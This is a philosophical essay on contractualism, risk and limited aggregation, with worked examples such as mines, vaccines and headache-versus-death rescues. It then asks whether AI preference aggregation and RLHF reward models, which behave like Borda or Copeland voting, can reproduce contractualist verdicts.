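Giving priority to people with high individual risks is less appealing when the people with low risks are numerous. In an example from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. You can clear the mine, but going out in bad weather will give you pneumonia. If the injury is a loss of 50 points and pneumonia a loss of 5, each labourer has an expected loss of only 0.5. Your loss would be larger, so under the ex ante test you may leave the mine there.

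James suggests treating this as an easy rescue. Each labourer has a substantial chance of grave harm, while you would suffer only a mild illness, so their claims need not be discounted by the exact odds. This works for a hundred labourers but not for a million, because each would then have only a tiny chance of injury, although one would still be maimed.

*Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) gives a more extreme case. A lottery will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. You can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Each New Yorker has a one in ten thousand chance of death, an expected loss of 0.01 points, so the ex ante test treats the risk like a headache and favors saving Ted.

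Adding a relevance threshold does not help if it applies to expected losses. With a threshold of one tenth, a risk of death counts against a certain death only if the risk is at least 10 per cent. A rescuer would then have to save Ted from certain death rather than save a million people who each had a 9 per cent chance of dying, although about 90,000 of them would die.

Frick accepts that the ex ante test cannot be all of morality. He thinks we also have reasons to promote well-being, and that these can favour the 800. Francis replies that simply adding up those reasons would let headaches outweigh deaths again. Frick could limit the reasons so that deaths count and headaches do not, but then they would give the right answers by themselves, and it is unclear what individual complaints would add. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) considers public health,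 where helping those most at risk can conflict with saving the greatest number. John finds that ex ante contractualism captures many people's intuitions about such cases but may not provide a complete ethics of risk.

### Deciding by results

Reibetanz Moreau thinks the labourer who will step on the mine has a complaint of full strength. Everyone knows from the start that one person will be maimed, and not knowing who it will be is no reason to give his injury less weight. On the ex post view, the vaccine was not in the interest of the children who die, even though it may seem to be in every child's interest beforehand.

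But the same reasoning condemns much of ordinary life. Fried (2011) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* that a ban on such risks would rule out virtually all action. Driving, flying and building skyscrapers all eventually kill someone, and that person would have a stronger complaint than anyone who had to do without these activities. The economist and philosopher John Broome called this kind of result "moral gridlock". Scanlon thought that forbidding such activities would be "too confining", and he required reasonable precautions instead.

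Fried tests that answer with a hypothetical stadium that would give 100,000 spectators $100 worth of enjoyment each per year. Spending $1 million on safety during construction would leave four expected deaths among passers-by, spending $10 million would leave two, and spending $50 billion would leave one. No amount would prevent every death. Going from the first budget to the second costs $4.5 million per life saved, while going from the second to the third costs almost $50 billion to save one more. Most people would call the second budget reasonable and the third absurd. But to explain why, they have to compare one person's risk of death with what everybody else would pay, which is the kind of comparison Scanlon's test was meant to replace.

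Another reply is to keep the ex post view but discount a complaint by the chance that anyone will be in a position to make it. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) examines this idea with cases based on work by Otsuka. A government must stop a disaster in one of two ways. If it chooses the first, a man in Florida called Bob Johnson will certainly lose his leg. The second endangers forty million Californians, with one expected death in every version of the case.

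| Case | What endangers the Californians | Chance that anyone dies | Strongest complaint after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud that will kill the one person with a certain genetic predisposition | Certain | 100 |
| Wheel | A roulette wheel that will kill one person at random | Certain | 100 |
| Guns | A separate gun for each person, with a one in forty million chance of firing | 63% | 63 |
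| Gas | A gas with a one in forty million chance of killing everyone | One in forty million | 0.0000025 |

If Bob's leg is worth 20 points, the discounted test protects the Californians in the first three cases and Bob in the fourth, even though the expected number of deaths is the same in every case. Steuwer argues that ex post contractualists should want to treat these equal expected losses alike, and can do so only by adding up the forty million tiny complaints in Gas. But if they add up those complaints, it is hard to see why they should not also add up the football viewers' complaints against Jones. Ex post views therefore also neglect some statistical victims.

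In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) denies that equal expected losses always deserve equal treatment. Suppose you must either fire a six-chamber revolver holding one bullet at someone, once, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. Zameska would destroy the box. Contractualism is about what we can justify to actual people, and the person facing the revolver certainly exists. If you fire the revolver and the box turns out to be empty, you have put someone at risk for nobody's sake. This gives contractualists a reason to favour identified victims in some cases, but it does not explain the difference between Wheel and Gas, since all forty million Californians exist in both.

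### Does risk force contractualists to aggregate?

Fried thinks contractualists face a dilemma, because the ex ante view usually gives the same answers as summing, while the ex post view forbids almost everything. She says many of them use both in practice, giving full weight to harms that are certain to occur and discounting uncertain ones. Scanlon, for example, would stop the broadcast of a match to rescue Jones, but he would allow a company to build new transmission towers although some of its workers will probably suffer equally bad accidents.

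Fried doubts that certainty can justify this difference. No single act is certain to harm anyone, since even a loaded gun can misfire, while almost any kind of act will harm someone if people do it often enough. Since real decisions nearly always involve uncertainty, contractualists who accept this compromise would decide almost all of them by summing. The special treatment of people like Jones becomes a "luxury concession" that contractualists can make because such cases are rare.

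James Lenman tries to combine the two viewpoints. The parents of a child killed by a careful lorry driver may judge his conduct after the accident, but they must allow for what he could have known before it. Fried replies that if the parents must accept any conduct that was reasonable beforehand, their later viewpoint makes no difference, and that if they need not accept it, the driver cannot know how to behave.

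More generally, Fried argues that people want both to pursue their own projects and to be safe from harm. Since most projects put others at some risk, any rule must trade one person's freedom against another's safety. This seems right, but a rule can make that trade without maximizing total benefit. The ex ante test, for example, trades risks against benefits and still protects the town from the dump. Fried accepts that this is a real alternative to summing, but a limited one, because most accidents come from risks that people share fairly evenly, and giving a veto to every group with more than its share would bring back gridlock.

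Fried also sets aside whether contractualists might reach the same verdicts for a different reason. The reason matters a great deal to James, who thinks contractualism can permit officials to use cost-benefit analysis while ruling out the kind of aggregation that makes utilitarianism objectionable. An official who adds up costs because everyone could accept the policy has to stop when somebody has a good objection to it, whereas a utilitarian doesn't.

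### Counting the risk as a burden of its own

Suikkanen proposes to judge complaints after the outcome is known, but to let people complain about risks as well as harms. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith's life and the gun does not fire, Smith still has a complaint about the risk. If it does fire, Smith has that complaint and a much stronger one about his death. Since both complaints are Smith's, adding them together does not violate the individualist restriction.

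In the vaccine case, a child whose leg is paralysed by Vaccine 1 can therefore complain about the paralysis and about having lived under a policy that made it certain. A child who dies under Vaccine 2 can complain about the death and about a much smaller risk. Suikkanen leaves open how strongly risks should count. Suppose the complaint about a risk is w times the expected loss. The complaint against Vaccine 1 then has strength 20 + 20w, and the complaint against Vaccine 2 has strength 100 + 0.1w. Vaccine 2 is permissible if w is greater than about 4.

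For the headache treatment, the complaints are 100 + 0.0001w against giving it and 0.01 + 0.01w against withholding it. The treatment is permissible only if w is more than 10,100. A contractualist could therefore set w at 10, for example, and allow the vaccine but not the headache treatment. Many people would welcome that combination, which neither the pure ex ante view nor the pure ex post view allows.

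The proposal also lets the number of people matter without adding their complaints, because someone is more likely to belong to a large group than to a small one. But we cannot derive a value for w from the idea that risks are burdens. It also seems odd that danger could be a heavier burden than the harm. With w at 10, a child who loses the use of a leg has a complaint of 20 points about the leg and 200 about having been certain to lose it.

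### Limited aggregation when outcomes are uncertain

Limited aggregation faces a further problem when risk is involved. A claim can be small because the loss is small, as with a headache, or because a great loss is unlikely, as with a one in ten thousand risk of death. These two have the same expected value on the running scale, but Francis thinks they should be treated differently. Suppose you can save either a hundred Texans from certain death or eight million New Yorkers from a one in ten thousand chance that they will all die. The expected number of deaths among the New Yorkers is 800. On Francis's view, their claims are relevant because they concern death, even though each is worth only 0.01 points. Together they come to 80,000 points, against 10,000 for the Texans, so you should save the New Yorkers.

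Steuwer objects to counting every small risk of death as relevant. Suppose a rescuer can save either of two people from death, but saving one of them means calling an ambulance, which puts other road users at a tiny risk. If that risk always counts, it must determine who is saved. This resembles Kamm's sore throat case, and people who do not want a sore throat to settle whom to save may feel the same about the risk from the ambulance. Still, letting that risk break a tie seems less bad than leaving 800 people to die in order to save one.

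Horton argues in *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017) that the rule of minimizing the strongest individual complaint has implausible results in some risky cases, whether one judges complaints before or after the outcome is known. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), he uses risk to argue that no version of limited aggregation can be adequate.

Suppose a doctor gives the headache treatment to one willing person, who gains 0.01 points and has an expected loss of 0.0001. Most people would allow this. Now suppose the doctor treats a million people, one at a time, with independent risks. The chance that somebody dies is 63 per cent, so the strongest ex post complaint, discounted by that chance, is 63 points. No number of headaches is relevant to a complaint that large. A limited aggregationist who judges this way must therefore permit every dose but forbid the programme, even though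 the programme consists only of those doses. One could reply, as with Horton's buttons, that a series of permissible acts need not be permissible as a whole, but that reply is especially uncomfortable here because every patient wants the treatment and none of them affects the others.

Using expected points also assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk. Cibinel's *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) discusses a dilemma from Simon Blessenohl that arises when people's attitudes differ. In the invented example below, a coin toss determines how well two people fare.

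| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 100, Bob 60 | Ann 0, Bob 60 |
| Option B | Ann 40, Bob 100 | Ann 40, Bob 0 |

Option A gives Ann 100 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and gives Bob 60 either way. Option B gives Ann 40 either way and gives Bob 100 on heads and nothing on tails. Ann is cautious and prefers the certain 40 to the gamble, while Bob prefers the gamble to the certain 60, so both prefer B. But A has the better outcome by both summing and leximin, whichever way the coin lands. On heads, A gives people 100 and 60 while B gives them 100 and 40. On tails, A gives them 60 and 0 while B gives them 40 and 0. The ex post test also favours A, since the strongest complaint is always 60 points against B and 40 against A. An ex ante test that respects people's own attitudes to risk favours B.

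Cibinel argues that the right account of people's complaints offers a way out of the dilemma. But a contractualist must first decide whether caution is a generic reason or a personal taste. If it is only a taste, Ann cannot rely on it when she objects to option A. Scharding (2021) gives such tastes more weight in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, arguing that people could reasonably reject a fixed limit on risks because their preferences about risk differ.

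### Whose information, and over how many decisions

Before comparing complaints, the chooser has to settle whose information determines the risk. If it is the chooser's own, a health agency could make the headache treatment permissible by not ordering the blood test that would identify Nora. Frick can reply that the agency may treat her as unknown only if identifying her would be impossible or too burdensome. Steuwer thinks her complaint should not depend on whether anyone knows or could find out who she is. If her genes already determine that the treatment will kill her, she has a complaint of 100 points now. The complaint is 0.0001 points only if her death is still a matter of chance when the agency acts.

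In support, Steuwer imagines a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. They have different diseases, and the doctor does not know who has which. But the doctor does know that any treatment that is better for one will be worse for the other. It would therefore be a mistake to treat their interests as free of conflict, even though both patients have the same prospects from the doctor's point of view.

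Steuwer's version is the most principled answer to the blood test problem, but it may be nearly as restrictive as the ex post view. When a vaccine kills one child in a thousand, the cause is often likely to be something about the child that doctors have not yet discovered. If so, some children are already certain to die if they receive the vaccine, and their complaints have full strength. Whether a government may use Vaccine 2 would then depend on whether the vaccine's failures come from chance or from undiscovered biology, and most people would not think they needed to know that to decide.

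The chooser must also decide how many decisions to judge together. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people receive it, one can describe the risk as one in a million for each person or as ten expected deaths in total. Lenman suggests that governments should be stricter than individual drivers because small risks spread over a large population are certain to hurt someone. Fried objects that the driving and the danger are the same under either description. James explains the difference better by pointing out that a driver can do little about the tiny risk that remains when they obey every traffic rule, while a regulator can see the pattern over thousands of trips and change the rules.

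Judging decisions together can also change how strong someone's complaint is. A person who has the headache treatment a thousand times gains 10 points and accepts about a one in a thousand chance of dying from it, an expected loss of 0.1. Similarly, the poor town's objection to the dump might be weaker if its residents gained more from the city's other policies than they lost from this one. Counting other policies could also strengthen the objection, if the city had already put the incinerator there. Fried points out that contractualists have not said which policies to include or over what period.

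## Which verdicts preference aggregation cannot reach

In each row below, a rescuer can either save one person from death or save everyone in the group on the left. The vote assumes that people vote for their own rescue, and limited aggregation uses the threshold of one tenth.

| One death or | Sum | Majority vote | Leximin | Strongest single complaint | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
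| 5 deaths | The five | The five | The five | Tie | The five |
| 3 paraplegias | The three | The three | The one | The one | The three |
| 25 lost fingers | The 25 | The 25 | The one | The one | The one |
| 10,001 headaches | The 10,001 | The 10,001 | The one | The one | The one |

The sum and the vote agree throughout, but only because each group is large enough to tip the sum. The number of people affects leximin's verdict only in the first row, where the worst-off people tie and the next worst-off person therefore matters. In the other rows, letting the one die leaves somebody worse off than paraplegia would, however many people face it. The tie in the fourth column is the numbers problem again. The verdict on fingers in the last column depends on the threshold, and the 25 would win under the lower one that Voorhoeve tentatively suggests.

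Whether an AI that aggregates preferences could reach the verdicts on the right depends on what counts as aggregating.

### Adding everything up

In a plain sum, enough headaches will outweigh a graver harm as long as each headache has any weight. Giving headaches zero weight would avoid this, but then curing a headache would count as no better than leaving it, even when nothing else was at stake.

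Harsanyi's 1955 theorem makes the sum hard to avoid. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use it to justify their own focus on sums in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Suppose a group's preferences about risky prospects satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Then the group must rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Changing the weights does not solve the problem, because they are attached to particular people, and anyone might be the one who is dying.

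Meeting the conditions only roughly doesn't help much either. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a group departs from the Pareto conditions by no more than a certain amount, its utility stays within half that amount of a weighted sum. If everyone's weight is one and the permitted departure is 10 points, the group's utility can differ from the total by at most 5 points for any outcome. The group would still have to prevent 11,001 headaches rather than one death, compared with 10,001 if it met the conditions exactly.

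Leximin violates one of the theorem's axioms, so the theorem does not apply to it. When applied to possible outcomes, leximin rules out accepting any chance of death, however small, to cure headaches.

### Making the worse off count for more

An aggregator can also add up well-being after giving extra weight to people who have less of it. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe a family of rules that add up u^(1−α)/(1−α) across people, where u is a person's well-being. At α = 0 this is the plain sum. At α = 1 the rule adds up log u instead, which ranks options by the product of everyone's well-being (the Nash product). As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters.

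If a person who dies is at level zero, then once α reaches 1, any outcome containing a death counts as infinitely bad, and five deaths are no worse than one. Moore and colleagues avoid this by keeping every level at one or above. Adding one point to everyone's level does the same here, putting a person who dies at 1 and an unharmed person at 101. The table shows how many people it then takes to outweigh one death.

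| α | Paraplegias | Headaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the sum) | 3 | 10,001 |
| 1 (the product) | 10 | about 46,600 |
| 2 | 153 | about 1 million |
| 3 | about 5,900 | about 51.5 million |
| 4 | about 291,000 | about 3.5 billion |
| 5 | about 16 million | about 263 billion |

Under any finite weighting, enough headaches outweigh a death. The death lowers the weighted total by some finite amount D, and each headache lowers it by some amount H above zero, so more than D/H headaches lower it by more than the death does. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne make the same complaint in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* about every view that gives the worse off finite extra weight.

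But there are only about 8 billion people. At α = 5, more than thirty times that many would need to have headaches before the headaches outweighed a death, so in practice they never would. Under the same rule, one person's life would also outweigh millions of paraplegias, which contradicts the verdict in the second row that limited aggregation was designed to keep.

Setting the weights by hand works better. A death can stay at 100 points and paraplegia at 40, with a headache counted as a hundred-millionth of a point. If all 8 billion people alive had a headache, the total would be 80 points, still less than one death. The same holds whenever a death has more than 8 billion times the weight of a headache. Three paraplegias, at 120 points, still outweigh a death.

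The large ratio has to appear somewhere on the scale between death and headaches. The earlier chain from one death down to 14,000 headaches had five steps. If the first step stays as it is, the ratios at the other four must multiply to about 3.2 billion, or nearly 240 each if they are equal. Someone could accept without absurdity that it would then take about 240 lost fingers to outweigh one paraplegia, rather than the nine required by the running figures.

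An AI with these weights would agree with a contractualist about headaches in any case it was likely to meet, but for a different reason. The contractualist thinks headaches are the wrong kind of harm to weigh against a life, while the AI refuses to sacrifice a life to prevent headaches because too few people would have them. If it also counted future generations, there might be enough headaches to outweigh the life.

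### One ranking for every case

A rule can return a single consistent ranking without being a sum of this kind. Leximin does, and it refuses headaches in any number. It refuses the paraplegias too, so one might suppose that the mixed verdicts of limited aggregation are beyond any consistent ranking. They are not. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, proposes a rule that combines two quantities: how far people fall below a floor, added up across everyone beneath it, and the average well-being of the whole population. With floor θ and weight λ, the value of an outcome is

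V = λ × (sum of uᵢ − θ for everyone below θ) + (1 − λ) × (average of all uᵢ).

Put the floor at 90 and weight the two parts equally. The table gives the cost of leaving each side unsaved, as the total shortfall below 90 plus the drop in the average among the people in danger. (Halving both parts would change nothing.)

| One death or | Cost of leaving the group | Cost of leaving the one | Whom to save |
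|---|---|---|---|
| 5 deaths | 450 + 83.3 | 90 + 16.7 | The five |
| 3 paraplegias | 90 + 30 | 90 + 25 | The three |
| 25 lost fingers | 0 + 4.8 | 90 + 3.8 | The one |
| 10,001 headaches | 0 + 0.01 | 90 + 0.01 | The one |

Limited aggregation gives these same verdicts in all four rows. Extra headaches cannot change the last verdict, because nobody with a headache falls below the floor and headaches cannot lower the average by more than 0.01.

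The drawback is that the rule's verdicts depend on the size of the population. Suppose that in a society of five, one person below the floor loses 1 point so that the four people above it gain 2 points each. The shortfall grows by 1 and the average rises by 1.4, so the rule counts the change as an improvement. If two such societies each make this change, their combined shortfall grows by 2 but their overall average still rises by only 1.4, so the rule counts the same change as making things worse. Most theories satisfy a condition called replication invariance, which rules out such reversals.

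Rules that weight people by their rank, from worst off to best off, have a more drastic version of the problem. Sakamoto considers a million people whose weights fall by about 1 per cent with each rank. If these weights are applied to the square root of well-being, the rule ranks sparing one person a drop from 100 to 90 above raising 999,000 others from 100 to 300.

In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) show that some such drawback is unavoidable. Anyone who denies that tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off, and who accepts replication invariance, has to accept maximin. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne illustrate a later version of the result with 100 people who have nothing and 400 who have 200 points each. Suppose it is an improvement to give one poor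 person 3 points by taking 1 point from each rich person. Doing this for each poor person in turn leaves 100 people with 3 points and 400 with 100, so a consistent ranking cannot place the starting point above this result. In a society of one poor person and four rich ones, however, it seems better for the poor person to have nothing and the others 200 each than for the poor person to have 3 and the others 100 each, since 3 points is little beside 100 for each of four people. The large society is a hundred copies of this small one, so replication invariance requires the same ranking in both, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

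Refusing the small gains means giving up something else that looks obvious. Under leximin, even large gains to others cannot outweigh a trivial loss to the worst off. Sakamoto's rule violates replication invariance. The remaining option is to give up a consistent ranking, as limited aggregation does.

### The circle, and rules that look at the whole menu

The earlier circle ran through one death, three paraplegias and 25 lost fingers, compared two at a time. Call saving them D, P and F. No consistent ranking of D, P and F can match limited aggregation:

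1. Limited aggregation puts P above D, and F above P.
2. A consistent ranking that does this must also put F above D.
3. Limited aggregation puts D above F.

Sakamoto's rule breaks the circle at its second step. Under this rule, no number of lost fingers outweighs the three paraplegias, because a lost finger leaves a person above the floor.

The strongest-complaint test can also rank options in a cycle, although there is no sign of this in the rescue table. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove this with an example that uses square roots, but a simpler example with plain points also works.

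| | Ann | Bob | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Plan 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Plan 3 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Between plans 1 and 2, Bob's complaint of 10 against plan 2 is stronger than Cleo's complaint of 8 against plan 1. Between plans 2 and 3, Ann's complaint of 10 against plan 3 is stronger than Cleo's complaint of 8 against plan 2. But between plans 3 and 1, Cleo's complaint of 16 against plan 1 is stronger than any complaint against plan 3, since nobody would lose more than 10 under it. So plan 1 beats plan 2, plan 2 beats plan 3, and plan 3 beats plan 1.

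The test gives an answer again if people measure their complaints against the best they could get from any of the three plans. The strongest complaint is then 16 against plan 1 and 10 against each of the others. Plan 2 wins because the second strongest complaint against it is 8, compared with 10 against plan 3. But if plan 3, which nobody was going to choose, is removed, plan 1 wins. This violates a condition that economists call Alpha, on which an option that is permissible in a larger set stays permissible in any smaller set that contains it. Of Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, two accept Alpha and the third thinks it should be rejected.

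Many rules that everyone counts as preference aggregation also choose from a menu without giving the options a fixed ranking. Majority voting, for example, can favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. Voorhoeve's procedure takes each person's well-being under every available option and returns a choice, so it too is preference aggregation on a broad enough definition. On that definition, preference aggregation can reach any verdict that depends only on how much each person would gain or lose, and the question of which verdicts it cannot reach loses most of its interest. The result for consistent rankings is more useful, because an AI that maximizes any fixed score for outcomes has such a ranking.

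### Coin tosses and excluded reasons

Suppose two strangers each face death and a rescuer can save only one. Many people think the rescuer should toss a coin and would do wrong by simply picking. The expected total of a lottery is an average of the totals it might produce, so it never exceeds the highest of them. If saving either stranger counts for 100, the expected total is 100 whether the rescuer tosses a coin or picks. Summing over outcomes can therefore permit the toss but never require it.

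An aggregator that works with people's prospects can rank tossing a coin above simply picking which of the two strangers to save. Before the toss, each stranger has an expected 50 points, while picking gives one of them 100 and the other nothing, so both leximin and the product rank the toss higher. They would also rank a toss higher in the choice between David and the five, a difficulty that ex ante contractualism already has. The strangers might also value being given a chance. If each valued it at a single point, even a plain sum would rank the toss higher, because people's preferences would then include how the rescuer decides.

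Contractualists also exclude certain reasons, such as the pleasure some people take in others' lack of freedom. An aggregator can copy this by deleting those preferences before adding up the rest, but it needs a way to decide which ones to delete. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are morally acceptable, so the filter has to come from a moral view that someone already holds.

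Filtering also cannot add missing claims. It can remove the spectator's pleasure, but to count the claim of a depressed person who has reason to live and currently has no wish to, the aggregator would need a record of people's reasons. And if the filter removes headaches only when somebody's life is at stake, it has become a relevance threshold and produces the same circles.

### Voting on principles instead of outcomes

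People with headaches who would outvote a dying person to get relief might still reject any rule that lets headaches outweigh a life if they voted on the principle in advance. An AI that aggregated their attitudes to principles by simple majority would then put the life first, however many people had headaches, without adding up anyone's losses.

The majority could equally have voted for summing interests. The dying person would then have lost the vote and had no further ground for objecting, at least under that procedure, but their complaint would be as strong as before under Scanlon's test. A vote can therefore reach the contractualist verdict, but only if enough people happen to support it.

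Votes on principles can also conflict with votes on cases. Suppose three people consider whether to save 25 fingers instead of a life.

| | Many relevant claims can outweigh a death | A lost finger is relevant to a death | Save the 25 fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both principles, which together with the numbers imply that the fingers should be saved, but it also thinks the fingers should not be saved. Kornhauser and Sager described this kind of conflict in 1986, and *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* reports that it was later named the doctrinal paradox. Somebody has to decide whether the AI follows the vote on principles or the vote on the case, and settling that by another vote would need its own justification.

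A majority may adopt principles that cannot all be true. *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) reports a questionnaire study in which most participants rejected both the tyranny of aggregation, in which tiny gains to many outweigh a great loss to one, and the opposite tyranny, in which a tiny gain to the worst off outweighs great losses to many. Anyone who rejects both has to give up some other standard principle, such as replication invariance. If people voted on each principle separately, they might well approve the whole inconsistent set.

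### Is it a merit to be out of reach?

A verdict's being out of reach for every method of aggregating preferences is not evidence that the verdict is right. Rescuing people in alphabetical order would also lead to choices that no rule treating everyone alike could produce, and nobody would count that as a reason to do it.

The refusal to let someone die to cure headaches has a better argument behind it, that nobody could ask a stranger to die to relieve their own headache. If that is a good reason, the fact that a sum cannot reflect it counts against summing. The impossibility results give some support to utilitarians who distrust the intuition, since they show that the refusal conflicts with other principles that seem just as secure. But they do not show which principle is mistaken, and replication invariance is hardly more obvious than the wrongness of letting someone die to cure headaches.

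The circle is harder to defend. *Sources of transitivity* (2022) sets out the usual argument against circular preferences, which is that someone who has them will accept repeated losses to end up where they began. A rescuer on the way to save the 25 fingers should be willing to let one person have a headache in order to switch to the dying person, a second in order to switch to the three paraplegias, and a third in order to switch back to the fingers. The rescuer then saves the fingers as planned, and three people have headaches for nothing. Defenders of limited aggregation can answer that a rescuer who knows all three routes are open will choose the paraplegias and stay with them, but this answer helps only if the rescuer knows in advance which routes will open.

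*Is close enough good enough?* (Brown 2019) calls the underlying idea the Close Enough View, on which harms may be added up if and only if they are similar enough to the harm on the other side. The view is attractive when one considers a single pair of harms at a time. All four judgments in the rescue table fit within one consistent ranking, and the circle arises only with the additional judgment that 25 lost fingers outweigh three paraplegias. Someone less sure of that judgment than of the others could give it up and still hold that three paraplegias outweigh a death while headaches and lost fingers do not. They would have to accept a rule that depends on the size of the population, but that seems less bad than a circular ranking.

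### What preference training adds up

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. When annotators disagree, the reward model has to combine their conflicting preferences into one score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on how it does this.

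With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response, the standard method ranks responses by the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank saving the five first, tossing a coin second and saving David last. The other 40 per cent rank tossing a coin first, saving David second and saving the five last.

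| | Preferred to saving the five | Preferred to tossing a coin | Preferred to saving David | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Toss a coin | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Save David | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Under the Borda rule, the coin wins, although most annotators would rather save the five. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours compromises that few people strongly oppose. Many developers first replace the annotators' answers with the majority's answer to each comparison. Training then ranks responses by how many of these comparisons they win, which is known as the Copeland rule, and saving the five ranks first. The Borda rule would also favour saving the five if the set of responses contained four paraphrases of the coin proposal instead of one, because the paraphrases would compete with one another.

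Neither rule measures what anyone has at stake. If the annotators were the people affected and chose in their own interest, training would reproduce the majority-vote column of the rescue table, and two people with headaches would outvote one person facing death. But annotators usually have nothing to gain or lose, so their choices express opinions about which response is better. If nearly all of them would refuse to let someone die to cure headaches, the trained model will probably refuse too. Preference training can therefore reach contractualist verdicts that annotators already accept, much as a vote on cases can.

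Comparisons of this kind do not contain enough information to apply most of the other rules. Halpern and colleagues describe a choice between a response worth 2 to everyone and one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but multiplying people's values together favours the first. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the data look the same whether everybody is indifferent or two halves of the population strongly disagree, so no method can tell when a more egalitarian rule should change the verdict. Two comparisons from each annotator are enough under fairly mild assumptions.

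A reward model can also go against a unanimous preference, which no procedure in the rescue table does. Real reward models have to generalize to new responses, so they cannot score each one separately. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model which scores responses by a weighted combination of their features can rank one response below another that every annotator likes less.

Suppose instead that a single prompt describes all three groups, and every annotator judges each pair of options as limited aggregation requires when the third is unavailable. The judgments form a circle in which each option wins one comparison and loses one, so the reward model gives all three the same score even though the annotators agreed on every pair. It could still learn all three judgments if each pair had its own prompt, because it scores responses relative to a prompt. Nash learning from human feedback,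 a newer method, uses the comparisons directly without reducing them to scores. Given the same circle, it would choose each option a third of the time, so it would sometimes save the fingers and let somebody die.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a related result about ordinary training. If each person's utility is a weighted combination of known features, a model trained on pooled comparisons has, on average, the same effect on people's welfare as picking an annotator at random for each question and giving that person's answer. If the six people who need the drug were the annotators, and the features were rich enough, the model would save the five about five times in six. Developers would then have adopted the lottery vote from the numbers problem without anyone choosing it.

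Following a randomly chosen person's preference can be much worse than maximizing the total. The worst cases arise when a few people have a very strong preference and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, as in a choice between preventing one death and preventing many headaches. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in their four sets of real choices, which concerned kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and responses from language models.

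The researchers also tested a method that maximizes total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum. Its solution is always a weighted sum, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below their minimum. The weights depend on the set of people and choices, so the designer cannot fix them in advance. Among 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses, the plain sum, ordinary training and the random-person rule all left some worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The guarantee kept each person's loss within the limit the researchers set. Average welfare fell as they tightened the limit, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people.

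## Building a contractualist procedure into an AI

Preference training teaches a model the verdicts its annotators already favour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would start from agreed standards instead. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up those answers would support building it. But copyright holders could reasonably reject that decision, so developers might give them a veto.

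The argument for building a contractualist procedure into an AI is partly practical. People who disagree about what makes a society go well can still agree that a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, or that an assistant shouldn't help its user harm others. An AI that follows such standards doesn't have to estimate everybody's preferences and put them on one scale. Companies and governments also have little incentive to build an AI devoted equally to everyone's welfare, but they might accept standards that benefit them all. Where people can't meet to negotiate, the AI could follow standards they would have agreed to.

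These are reasons to choose standards by agreement, but they don't settle what an AI should do in a rescue. People might agree that an ambulance service should add up the years of life it can save. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also use "contractualist" broadly enough to cover both bargaining for mutual advantage and Scanlon's test, which differ greatly in how they weigh preventing one death against preventing many headaches. Whether a contractualist AI sums interests therefore depends on the calculation its designers build in.

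### Arguments with weights

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) turns Scanlon's test into a contest between arguments. For each person an act affects, the system records how strongly, from that person's perspective, the act promotes or violates values such as privacy. Every value whose weight reaches the person's threshold can become a separate argument for or against the act. Arguments with opposite conclusions attack each other, and an attack succeeds unless the attacking argument has the lower weight. The number of arguments on each side is irrelevant.

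Suppose a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell the smoker's partner. The smoker gives privacy a weight of 3. The partner gives autonomy a weight of 2, since knowing would help them make better-informed choices. With a threshold of 2, both arguments count, and the assistant keeps the secret because 3 is greater than 2. If the smoker had consented to disclosure, a separate rule would cancel the privacy argument, and the assistant would tell the partner.

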